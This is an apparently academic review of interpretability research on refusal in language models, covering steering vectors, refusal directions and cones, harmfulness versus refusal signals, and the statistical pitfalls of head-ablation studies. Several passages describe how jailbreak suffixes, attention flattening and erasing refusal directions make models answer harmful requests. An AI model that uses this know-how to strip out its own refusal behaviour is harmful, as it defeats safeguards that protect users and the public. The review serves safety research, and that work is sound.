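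The derivation suggests that refusal still depends on where heads attend. Steering puts the same vector on every token, so a head picks it up wherever it attends. But in an ordinary run, the signs of harm are in particular words, and a head has to attend to those words, or to a token that has already collected the signs, before it can pass them on. Zhou and colleagues broke refusals in Llama by flattening attention patterns, and Arditi and colleagues' suffix moved attention away from the request. Steering skips the step that both of these disrupt, so it reveals little about which heads detect harm.

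The decomposition also gives each head its own version of the vector, which Cheng and colleagues compared with the model's output vocabulary to see which words it favours. For one head in Gemma 2 2B, the top words were synonyms of "forbidden", both for the difference-in-means vector and for two others they had trained by gradient descent. One of those two had looked meaningless when compared with the vocabulary directly. They show only a selection from the top 20 words for each head, which will make each head's words look more consistent than they are.

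Another head in the same model worked against the steering. Its version of the vector seemed incoherent, but with the sign reversed it favoured words related to harm. One direction can thus push some heads towards refusal and others away from it, so a model can have both a refusal direction and heads that oppose refusal. Some of these heads may oppose refusal only as a side effect of how their weights transform a vector that is useful elsewhere.

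Cheng and colleagues also found that much of a steering vector is unnecessary. They estimated how strongly the output responds to each entry and set the least useful entries to zero. Most of the steering effect remained after they zeroed about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In the most extreme case, a Llama vector kept only 9 of its 3,072 entries, and attack success on one test set was only about 5% lower than with the full vector.

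It is unsurprising that simply dropping the smallest entries worked for up to about 80% of them, since those entries contribute little to the vector's length. Dropping entries at random worked for up to about 40%, which suggests that the signal is spread redundantly over many of them. The result suggests that a vector can lose most of its entries, and perhaps point in a rather different direction, and still control refusal. It doesn't directly show how many heads are involved, because a single head can write to every entry and many heads can write to the same one.

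### One direction or many

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenge the claim that a single direction carries refusal. They used gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

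In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the directions found by the search were about as effective as the difference in means when erased and on average more effective when subtracted, with smaller side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 when intact, 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction erased and 56.7 with the new direction erased. The difference-in-means direction evidently carries something besides refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also report that most candidate difference-in-means directions in the Qwen 2.5 models were unusable because their side effects were too large.

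They then searched for several perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at once, such that every mixture of them with non-negative weights also has the two properties:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of more than one dimension in which any direction can switch refusal on or off. Each cone contains infinitely many directions, some at right angles to each other. This is clear evidence against one uniquely important direction.

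A model with a cone can still base its decision to refuse on a single quantity, however. Suppose a model refuses if the sum of its positions along $b_1$ and $b_2$ is above 4. A harmful request puts it at 3 on each, so the sum is 6 and it refuses. Erasing either direction lowers the sum to 3, and the model complies. A harmless request puts it at 0 on each, and adding 5 along either direction makes it refuse. Every mixture in between the two directions has the same effects, so this model has a two-dimensional cone even though its decision depends on one sum.

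Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because erasing one in an early layer can change what later layers write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also define a stricter condition, representational independence, under which intervening on one direction doesn't change the other's expression across the layers. They found several directions that meet this condition and still control refusal, and concluded that distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

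The two-direction model would pass this test too, since erasing $b_1$ leaves the position along $b_2$ at 3. So independence is good evidence for separate routes into the decision, but the routes could still meet later. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Their three kinds of vector pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). But the vectors acted through circuits that overlapped by about 90%, and each vector kept most of its effect when restricted to a circuit found for another. In each of the three models, about a tenth of the connections between components reproduced 85% of the steering effect, while random circuits twice that size reproduced less than 10%.

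Cheng and colleagues compared their vectors at only one layer per model, and these vectors were not the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Still, it seems more plausible that refusal has several inputs and a largely shared path to the output than that it relies on a single direction or wholly separate mechanisms. This would also explain some of the disagreement about heads. If different heads feed different directions in the cone, a ranking based on one direction will miss the heads that feed the others.

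### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The direction may also combine harmfulness and refusal, which the model represents separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. Activations at both positions can draw on the whole request. But when the researchers left out the closing template tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama-3-8B and by about 15 to 17 points in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. Much of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form only at the closing template tokens.

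To separate harmfulness from refusal, they used the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests that it answers and harmless ones that it refuses. For each layer and each of the two tokens, they computed the average activation for refused harmful requests, $\mu_{\text{rh}}$, and for accepted harmless ones, $\mu_{\text{ah}}$. They then checked which average a mistaken case resembles more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{rh}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{ah}})$$

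At the last token of the request, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama-2, this change appeared only in later layers. Testing these mismatched cases is a better design than comparing ordinary harmful and harmless requests, where harmfulness and refusal almost always go together.

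Zhao and colleagues then took one direction from each token and steered with each separately. Either could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, they followed a harmless request with a question, such as whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is no. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, as if the model now judged the request harmful, while steering along the refusal direction left it at no.

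The first half of this result is persuasive, because a vector that only triggered refusals should not produce a yes. The second half is weaker, because a refusal direction probably makes negative openings such as "No" more likely whatever the question is, and this could hide a change in the model's judgement. The test shows that the two directions do different things, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction has no effect on the judgement of harm.

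If the separation holds, it resolves a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues noted. They found that an adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while earlier work had found a harmfulness direction that such suffixes barely changed. Both findings can be true if the suffix affects the model's decision to refuse but not its recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal mostly in place. A detector based on that signal performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content.

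Yin, Han and Li found that jailbreaks weaken some heads while others keep responding. This gives some support to the idea that some heads mainly contribute to the decision to refuse and others mainly detect harm. But they sorted both groups by a single refusal direction, so their results can't confirm that the heads that keep responding represent harmfulness itself. A more direct test would measure each head's output along both of Zhao and colleagues' directions, at both tokens.

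## What a rise or fall after removal can show

People who hold the fourth view accept that removing certain heads changes what a model does, but they doubt that the change shows where the behaviour comes from. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call ablation "an unreliable tool" because other parts of the model can compensate for the removed one.

If a model refuses less often after researchers remove an attention head, the head may have contributed to refusal. But the removal may also have given later layers inputs unlike any in training, so that they work badly, or other components may have changed their outputs in response. If the model refuses more often, the head may have opposed refusal, though the same two side effects could also explain the rise. One ablation effect is a single number, so researchers can't use it alone to tell these causes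 apart. Most of the careful attempts to do so use tasks much simpler than refusal, where researchers can work out what each head does.

### Heads that lower the right answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, finishes a sentence that names two people. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher raw score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, averages 3.56.

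Three heads in the later layers, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two other heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. When Wang and colleagues replaced what these two heads send directly to the output with what they send on sentences about unrelated people, the logit difference rose sharply. They called the two heads negative name movers and guessed that these heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

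McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of the two heads on ordinary web text and found that it lowers the score of words that earlier components predict because they have already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about Mary, the head does the same to the name that the name movers copy, but that name happens to be correct, so the head looks harmful.

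To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the result with removing its direct contribution altogether. If $D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, the share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

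The head also improves the model's predictions overall. Removing its direct contribution changes GPT-2 small from somewhat overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues found weaker versions of the same behaviour in Pythia, another family of models, but they don't know why training produces such heads.

A head can therefore consistently make the right answer less likely on one test and still be useful to the model. Some refusal suppression heads, or some of Singh's compliance heads, might be of this kind. For example, a head might weaken whatever reply the model is about to give, pushing against refusal when the request is harmful and against answering when it is harmless. An experimenter who tests only harmful requests would see only the first effect and might conclude that the head exists to defeat safety training.

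Removals that improve performance also occur in models with no safety training. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed each of 96 heads in the part of an English-to-French translation model that reads the source sentence. Only eight removals changed the quality score significantly, and four of those raised it, by 0.15 to 0.24 points from a base of 36.05. The effects of removing heads on a second set of texts, from a different source, correlated with the original effects at above 0.5, so they weren't wholly specific to one test. Michel and colleagues didn't investigate what the four heads do, but their result makes it less surprising that some removals improve a model's ethical choices. A circuit devoted to compliance is only one possible reason for such an improvement.

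### Components that react to a removal

Wang and colleagues also removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers picked out the eight with the largest direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of them already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, while the other four were more varied. The three heads that normally supply the answer would seem almost irrelevant if judged only by the effect of removing them.

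Arditi and Obeso's six heads in Llama-2 are similarly puzzling, because copying their outputs could trigger a refusal but removing them didn't prevent one. Backup heads that change their output to compensate when the six are removed would explain this. So would other components that were already writing along the same direction and don't change after the removal.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads were a product of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named player plays. For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect, meaning how much its own output raises the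 score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, reran the later layers, and measured every direct effect again.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed much more than before. Late MLPs, which lower the score of the favoured answer in the intact model, lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. But the researchers removed whole attention layers, which is a much larger intervention than removing one head.

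Rushing and Nanda repeated the test on single heads and ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on an unrelated text and compared the change in the score of the correct next token with the change in the head's own direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair corresponds to the second term of $\Delta p$ in the previous section, measured on the next token instead of a refusal direction. Rushing and Nanda measured it on a million tokens with Pythia-1B and on varying amounts of text with other models. In every model family they tried, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair.

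Self-repair varied widely around these averages. For the same head, it was nearly absent on some tokens and larger than the head's whole contribution on others. When self-repair exceeds the head's contribution, removing a head that was helping improves the prediction, so a rise after removal doesn't prove that the head was working against the behaviour. Rushing and Nanda studied only heads' direct effects on the output, so it is unclear how often this happens with heads that act through later components, as a head that detects harm probably would.

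Copy suppression is one cause of self-repair. When a name mover no longer predicts "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the score of "Mary" by less. According to McDougall and colleagues, the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed. The rest comes from other components, notably the backup heads. GPT-2 small therefore compensates both by adding more support for the answer and by suppressing it less, and a single ablation effect can't show which of these happened.

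### What removing pairs and groups reveals

In the first section's three-head example, head A contributes +3 to the refusal total, B +1 and C −2, which makes 2. Suppose B is a backup whose contribution rises to +3 when A is removed. The total without A is then $3 - 2 = 1$, so the measured effect of removing A is −1, although A had contributed +3. Removing B alone also gives −1. The two heads therefore look equally important, and the model seems able to refuse without either one.

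Suppose instead that B never changes, but C works like a copy suppression head and writes −2 only because A is active. Without A, C writes nothing, and the total is again 1. Removing any one of the three heads gives the same result as before, but removing them in pairs gives different results.

| Removed | Effect if B backs up A | Effect if C responds to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −1 |
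| C | +2 | +2 |
| A and B | −4 | −2 |
| A and C | +1 | −1 |

The interaction between two heads $h$ and $k$ is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{hk} = \Delta_{hk} - \Delta_h - \Delta_k$$

The interaction term is zero if the heads act independently. In the backup model, $I_{AB}$ is $-4 + 1 + 1 = -2$ and $I_{AC}$ is zero. In the suppression model, $I_{AB}$ is zero and $I_{AC}$ is $-1 + 1 - 2 = -2$. Removing pairs of heads thus identifies which head compensated for A. If C only responds to A, then C is part of the mechanism that regulates A, and it would be misleading to count it as part of a second, competing circuit.

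Interactions between heads are large in real models. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by a quick estimate of importance and removed the least important first, 10% at a time. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT, a model for classifying text, without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply, even though most heads had seemed dispensable when removed one at a time. Removing heads in the order of their single ablation effects worked less well than using the quick estimate, so single ablations were not the best available guide to which heads a model can lose together.

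Intervening on several layers together can also have a larger effect than the sum of intervening on each alone. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted a factual prompt, then restored the outputs of some MLP layers from a run on the intact prompt. Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring layers together gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each alone. They suggest that several layers may jointly complete a step that none can complete alone. The sycophancy heads discussed earlier under role-play showed the opposite pattern.

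Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute. The 160 heads in Singh's experiment form 12,720 pairs, and the 1,024 heads in a model such as Llama-2-7b-chat form more than half a million. Singh could start with the 63 labelled heads, which form 1,953 pairs. But this would miss pairs of heads that back each other up perfectly, because removing either one alone changes nothing, so both count as neutral.

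Wang and colleagues devised a check for such omissions. They claimed that 26 heads do most of the work of choosing the right name, and keeping only this circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference. To find out whether the circuit was complete, they removed the same group $K$ of its heads from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compared the resulting scores $F$:

$$\big|\,F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

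A large gap means that the full model has backup components that the circuit lacks. The gap was small for groups chosen at random and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But a search for groups that maximise the gap found one where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score. The circuit's list of heads was incomplete in ways that ordinary group removals didn't detect, even though the circuit is one of the most closely studied in any language model and covers a far simpler behaviour than refusal.

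### Inputs that later layers never met

Rushing and Nanda first took self-repair for something the model does on purpose, then found that part of it is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. The score of the correct token changes by

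$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by $0.3 - 0.51 = -0.21$, a drop of less than half the head's contribution. If $S/S'$ is 1.05, the score changes by $0.75 - 0.525 = +0.225$. The model then scores the right token higher without a head that was supporting it, even though no other head has changed its output.

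Rushing and Nanda closely examined one head on the tokens where it mattered most. Zeroing the head shortened the residual stream every time, while replacing its output with that from another text did so 91% of the time. For another head, in the last layer of a small Pythia model, zeroing could raise the correct token's score even where the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that the rescaling of the shortened stream contributes around 30% overall, though they describe this in one place as a share of the self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect.

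The final rescaling matters less for Singh's results than one would expect from these numbers. It multiplies all token scores by the same factor, so it can't change which is highest. If the model always takes the most likely token, the final rescaling therefore can't change its choice of action. Rescaling inside the network can, because it changes the inputs to later layers, and Gemma 2 normalises at more points than Pythia does.

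Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the measured effect of ablation as a mixture of deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information about the prompt that the component carried. Spoofing replaces it with false information. Later layers may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurs without ablation. An experimenter who wants to know what the component contributed needs to measure the effect of deletion alone.

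Their solution is to replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_{a}(x),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is the prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Any constant deletes all the component's information about the prompt, so if a second constant does more damage than $a^{*}$, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

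Li and Janson compared several forms of ablation on the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small. The reference method, in the last column of the table, replaces a component's output with the output it produces when the sentence has different names, which disturbs the model relatively little.

| What replaces the component's output | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect, median component | Rank correlation with the reference method |
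|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output on another random sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Least damaging constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the effect of zeroing came from what the zeros did to later layers. Zeroing also gave the ranking that agreed least with the reference. This is a serious concern for experiments that rely on zeroing, such as Singh's. But the median covers all heads and MLPs, most of which probably matter little for choosing a name, so it doesn't show that nine tenths of every large effect is spurious.

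Optimal ablation has two drawbacks here. It measures distance from the intact model's predictions, so it counts any change as damage and does not record the change's direction. Like replacing a head's output with its average, it also hides any influence the head has equally on every prompt, such as a constant push toward compliance. Li and Janson's definition would attribute the whole effect of zeroing such a head to spoofing, even if the model really would refuse more without it.

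### How the method can change the answer

The choice of method can even reverse the sign of a head's apparent effect. One early head in GPT-2 small detects that a name has occurred twice, which helps the model rule out "John". Zhang and Nanda tested it by either swapping the second "John" for another name or adding random noise to its vector, then restoring the head's output from a run on the intact sentence. The head appeared to make the model's answers worse with the noise but not with the swap. The noise had broken the mechanism being tested. The head's attention from the second "John" to the first had largely disappeared, probably because the head reads the noisy vector almost directly.

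Whether a head is detected also depends on the score. Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers with the logit difference, but missed one under name swapping when they used the probability of the right name. Swapping the names had already lowered that probability to 0.03, so a negative name mover could lower it by at most another 0.03, and detection required a fall of about 0.027. Zhou and colleagues' attack success rate also has little room to fall in Llama-2-7b-chat, where it starts close to zero.

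Results vary even more for whole circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices an experimenter must make, including what to replace an output with and whether to remove whole components or only the connections between them. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of these choices. Miller and colleagues then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads, which had scored 87% with the original method. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

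A score above 100% means that the model does better with everything outside the circuit removed. In an extreme case from another study, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit in a small Pythia model scored 3.48 times as high as the full model on one type of sentence. The discarded parts may have opposed the answer, or the altered inputs may have inflated the score, but the score alone is not enough to tell which.

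Averages can also hide differences between prompts. In Miller and colleagues' tests, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the full model on average but not on many individual sentences. If removing heads improves some replies and worsens others, an average attack success rate or ethical score could hide this too.

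Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is the correct one. They used tiny transformers compiled from a known program, so the true mechanism was certain. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. Zeroing the connection destroys this information and breaks the program, while replacing its signal with one from another input of the same length changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, and three automatic search methods had seemed to fail because they left it out. When Miller and colleagues used the same form of ablation to search for the circuit and to define it, all three methods recovered it perfectly. Part of the disagreement about which heads carry safety may therefore arise because researchers asked different questions, since Zhou and colleagues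 flattened attention, Singh zeroed outputs, and others ranked heads without removing anything.

### What controls can rule out

Self-repair usually makes the effects of ablation smaller, so a large fall after removing a head is more likely to understate the head's importance than to exaggerate it. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, and that imperfect compensation won't hide them. McGrath and colleagues also expect ablation to remain somewhat informative because the compensation is incomplete.

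This defence works well for Zhou and colleagues' strongest heads in Llama, whose effects stood out from nearly all the others. It works less well for Singh's heads, where even the largest effect was only about three and a half times the threshold for labelling a head. Chance variation aside, moderate self-repair could move many heads across that threshold or keep them below it. The defence also does not help with improvements after a removal, since overcompensation and rescaling can both produce them.

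Removing randomly chosen heads tests for general disruption. If zeroing any head disrupted later layers enough to change the behaviour, removing random heads would have effects similar to removing the heads under test. In Izawa and colleagues' persona experiments, it didn't, and neither did removing the heads that produce answer letters. In Singh's experiment, 54 of the 160 removals changed almost nothing, which counts against the idea that zeroing a head always disturbs ethical choices. But a random head is a fair comparison only if its output is about as large as that of the head under test, because removing a larger output disturbs the residual stream more. Singh could check this by plotting each head's effect against the size of its output.

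Defenders can also compare a head's ablation effect with the sign of what it writes. Yin, Leong and colleagues chose refusal suppression heads because they wrote against refusal in the intact model, then found that removing them reduced harmful answers. Self-repair can't distort the measurement of what a head writes, because the experimenter hasn't removed anything, while the ablation effect includes effects that pass through later components. Disruption alone would be unlikely to make the two measurements agree across many heads. However, a copy suppression head would pass this test, since it writes against the answer and removing it raises the answer's score. To find out whether a suppression head merely responds to other heads, an experimenter would have to remove the heads that promote refusal and see whether the suppression head then writes less against refusal.

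Behaviour on harmless prompts helps to identify heads with a more general function. When Gautam and colleagues removed heads that help jailbreaks to succeed, replies to harmless instructions stayed near baseline. Removing a head that tempers every confident prediction should have changed those replies too. *PatchBench* (2026) applies a similar check to methods that steer a model's activations to correct harmful replies. It scores the correction on 50 prompts that each model failed, on generated prompts similar to those, and on MMLU. A similar test of head removal could use innocent requests that resemble harmful ones. On these requests, it would be easiest to distinguish a head that makes the model hesitate for any reason from one that responds to harm.

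## Whether the measured effects exceed chance

Apart from self-repair and disruption, chance may also account for part of a measured effect, even though a language model is a fixed calculation. If the model samples its answers, two runs on the same prompts can give different scores. A head may matter on the prompts the experimenter chose but not on others like them. Some of the model's choices are also so close that removing almost any head would change them.

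Singh's removal of 160 heads is a good test case because it used only 30 stories to label 63 heads. The paper gives no error bars for these effects, but its published figures allow a rough estimate of how much could be due to chance. The estimates that follow are not Singh's.

### How many changed answers make an effect

If the model switches from an action rated 0.05 to one rated 0.65 in a single story, the average over the 30 stories moves by 0.02, which is Singh's threshold for labelling a head. Even the largest effect, a total of about 2.1 over the 30 stories, could come from only a few changed answers.

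The standard error of an average is roughly how much the average would vary from one set of similar stories to another. If one story changes by 0.6 and the other 29 don't, the average effect is 0.02 and its standard error is also 0.02. Another 30 stories could easily contain no such change, or one in the opposite direction.

The intact model's score also depends on the stories. Playing the same character, the model scored 0.189 on these 30 stories and 0.167 on the full set of 205, a gap larger than the 0.02 threshold for labelling a head. This comparison is harsher than Singh's, which uses the same stories before and after each removal, so differences in difficulty cancel out. But the gap still suggests that 0.02 is a small difference on this scale.

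Repeated runs give another indication. On the 205 stories, the score under this character varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.004 in the trained model and 0.007 in the untrained one. Averages over fewer stories vary more:

$$0.004 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{205}{30}} \approx 0.010, \qquad 0.007 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{205}{30}} \approx 0.018$$

If the head experiment sampled answers in the same way, repeated runs with no heads removed would produce scores that vary by about 0.010 to 0.018. If the model always gave its most likely answer, the scores would not vary between runs, though they would still depend on which stories were chosen. Running the intact model 20 times on the 30 stories would take little compute and would show how much the score varies between runs.

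### One bell curve, cut at two thresholds

Singh describes the alignment heads and compliance heads as two opposing populations. The counts can be compared with a simpler description, in which all 160 effects come from one bell curve centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 0.023, the expected number of heads with an effect larger than $t$ in either direction is

$$N(t) = 160 \times 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{0.023}\right)\right]$$

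where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Size of effect, in either direction | Heads expected from one curve | Heads in Singh's results |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 54 | 54 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 45 | 43 |
| Above 0.02 | 61 | 63 |
| 0.054 or more (part of the row above) | 3 | At least 10 |

The first three rows match closely, partly because the width of the curve was chosen to fit them. They show that a single spread of effects, cut at +0.02 and −0.02, yields an "alignment" group and a "compliance" group of about the right total size. Two separate clusters should leave a gap around zero, but heads are most common there. The uneven split between 38 and 25 is weak evidence against a single spread, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time if each of the 63 labelled heads were equally likely to fall on either side.

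The last row fits less well. With three heads expected, ten or more would turn up only about once in a thousand experiments, if the effects are independent. A slightly wider curve, with a standard deviation of 0.025, still fits the other counts acceptably (it predicts 50 heads below 0.01 and 68 above 0.02) and raises the expected number of extreme heads to about five, but the observed number is still about twice that. Some of these heads may well have real effects. But heads also differ in the size of their outputs, and removing a large output may change more of the close choices. A mix of heads with large and small random effects produces more extreme values than a single bell curve.

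The counts alone don't show that there are two groups of heads, but they don't rule it out either, because real effects can also follow a bell curve. If each head influences many stories a little, for better in some and for worse in others, the average effects could form a bell curve even if none of them were due to chance.

The neutral heads are also weaker evidence than they look. The previous section counted the 54 removals with almost no effect against the idea that zeroing a head always disturbs ethical choices. But a removal can change several answers and still leave the average alone, if some improve and others get worse. Suppose every removal changed about five of the 30 choices by 0.3 each, in random directions. The averages would then have a standard deviation of

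$$\frac{0.3\sqrt{5}}{30} \approx 0.022$$

which is almost exactly the width of the fitted curve. The number of stories whose answer changed, reported for each head, would reveal whether the neutral heads really do nothing.

### Testing 160 heads at once

An experimenter who tests enough heads will find some large effects by chance. At the usual 5% level, 160 tests of heads that do nothing would give about eight false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on this kind of error, takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

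*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* produces the same error in a language model. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing, and checks many patterns of activation in each layer. Some correlate at the 5% significance level with whether the review is positive. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove these findings. The harder cases are effects that are clearly larger than chance would produce but no larger than those in a randomised network.

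The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 160 heads, each head's effect would need a probability below 0.05/160, or about 0.0003, of arising by chance. In a sign test, if removing a head has no consistent effect, each changed answer is equally likely to be better or worse, so three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. To get below 0.0003, thirteen answers would have to change, all in the same direction. The largest effect could meet this standard only if its total of 2.1 came from many small changes of about 0.16 each. Thirty stories are probably too few to confirm the effect of any single head, even if it is real.

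If variation between repeated runs were the only source of chance, the same correction would require an effect of about 0.038 using the lower estimate of that variation, or about 0.066 using the higher one. (This ignores chance variation in the intact model's score, which shifts all 160 effects equally.) All ten of the largest published effects exceed the lower threshold, but only two exceed the higher one. On this assumption, whether the other eight exceed chance depends on the size of the variation between runs, which Singh could measure but hasn't reported.

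Bonferroni's method may be too strict for a first search. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the heads an experimenter labels, which is more suitable for a list of candidates. Singh warns that 60 significance tests elsewhere in the paper are uncorrected, and bases the main claim about training on the larger set of stories instead. The head labels need the same caution, since they come from more comparisons on the same small number of stories.

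Ablation tests can still find effects after accounting for the number of heads tested. Michel and colleagues tested the 96 heads in their translation model at the 1% level, so about one false positive would be expected. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all four significant improvements they found, although their cause is still unknown.

### Measuring the same heads on new stories

The most informative check would be to measure all 160 effects again on different stories and see whether the same heads stand out. Singh already has 205 stories, so at least 175 were not used in the head experiment. If the two sets are the same size and luck affects them independently, the expected correlation between the two sets of effects is

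$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{real}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{real}} + \sigma^2_{\text{luck}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{real}}$ is the variance of the heads' lasting effects and $\sigma^2_{\text{luck}}$ is the variance added by the particular stories and runs. A correlation near zero would mean that the labels are mostly accidental, while a correlation of 0.8 would mean that most of the spread is real.

The correlation also indicates how much the largest effects are likely to shrink on a second set of stories. A head ranks at the top partly through luck that is unlikely to recur. If the effects follow a bell curve centred on zero and the correlation is 0.5, a head that scored −0.069 on the first set should average about −0.035 on the second. Singh chose heads and measured their effects on the same stories, which exaggerates the effects of the chosen heads.

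A high correlation would not prove that the heads have the roles Singh gives them. Removing a head with a large output might disturb the same kind of close choice on every set of stories, which would produce a repeatable effect whatever the head's role. An experimenter needs a control to rule this out.

### Random removals of the same size

Singh could leave all the heads in place and add a random vector to the residual stream, at the same layer and as long as the change that removing a given head makes there. If random vectors move the score as much as removing the head does, the head's particular output doesn't explain the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons of this general kind, including randomising one part of the network or rotating the activations at one layer. It also gives the smallest probability that a test with $B$ random draws can report:

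$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{B+1}$$

Twenty draws can give a p-value just below 5% for one head. Meeting the corrected threshold for 160 heads would take 3,199 draws per head. If the draws for different heads can be put on one scale and pooled, 20 per head would supply 3,200 in total. This would require 96,000 story choices, compared with 4,800 in the original experiment, which is feasible but takes substantial computation.

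In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) repeated their random comparisons. They studied everyday reasoning problems, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer when someone turns on the stove. Models and people make similar mistakes on these problems, and the researchers looked for the heads responsible for the similarity. They classified each head by whether it responds to a problem's structure (whether the food is on the stove or the table) or to details that shouldn't matter (whether the food is soup or stew).

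They then zeroed increasingly large groups of the highest-ranked heads of each kind and, for every group size, five random groups drawn from the remaining heads. The model's answers resembled people's answers much less after the removal of heads that respond to irrelevant details than after random removals. Removing the heads that respond to structure did less damage than random removals. Without the random groups for comparison, any damage from removing the structural heads could have been mistaken for evidence that those heads matter.

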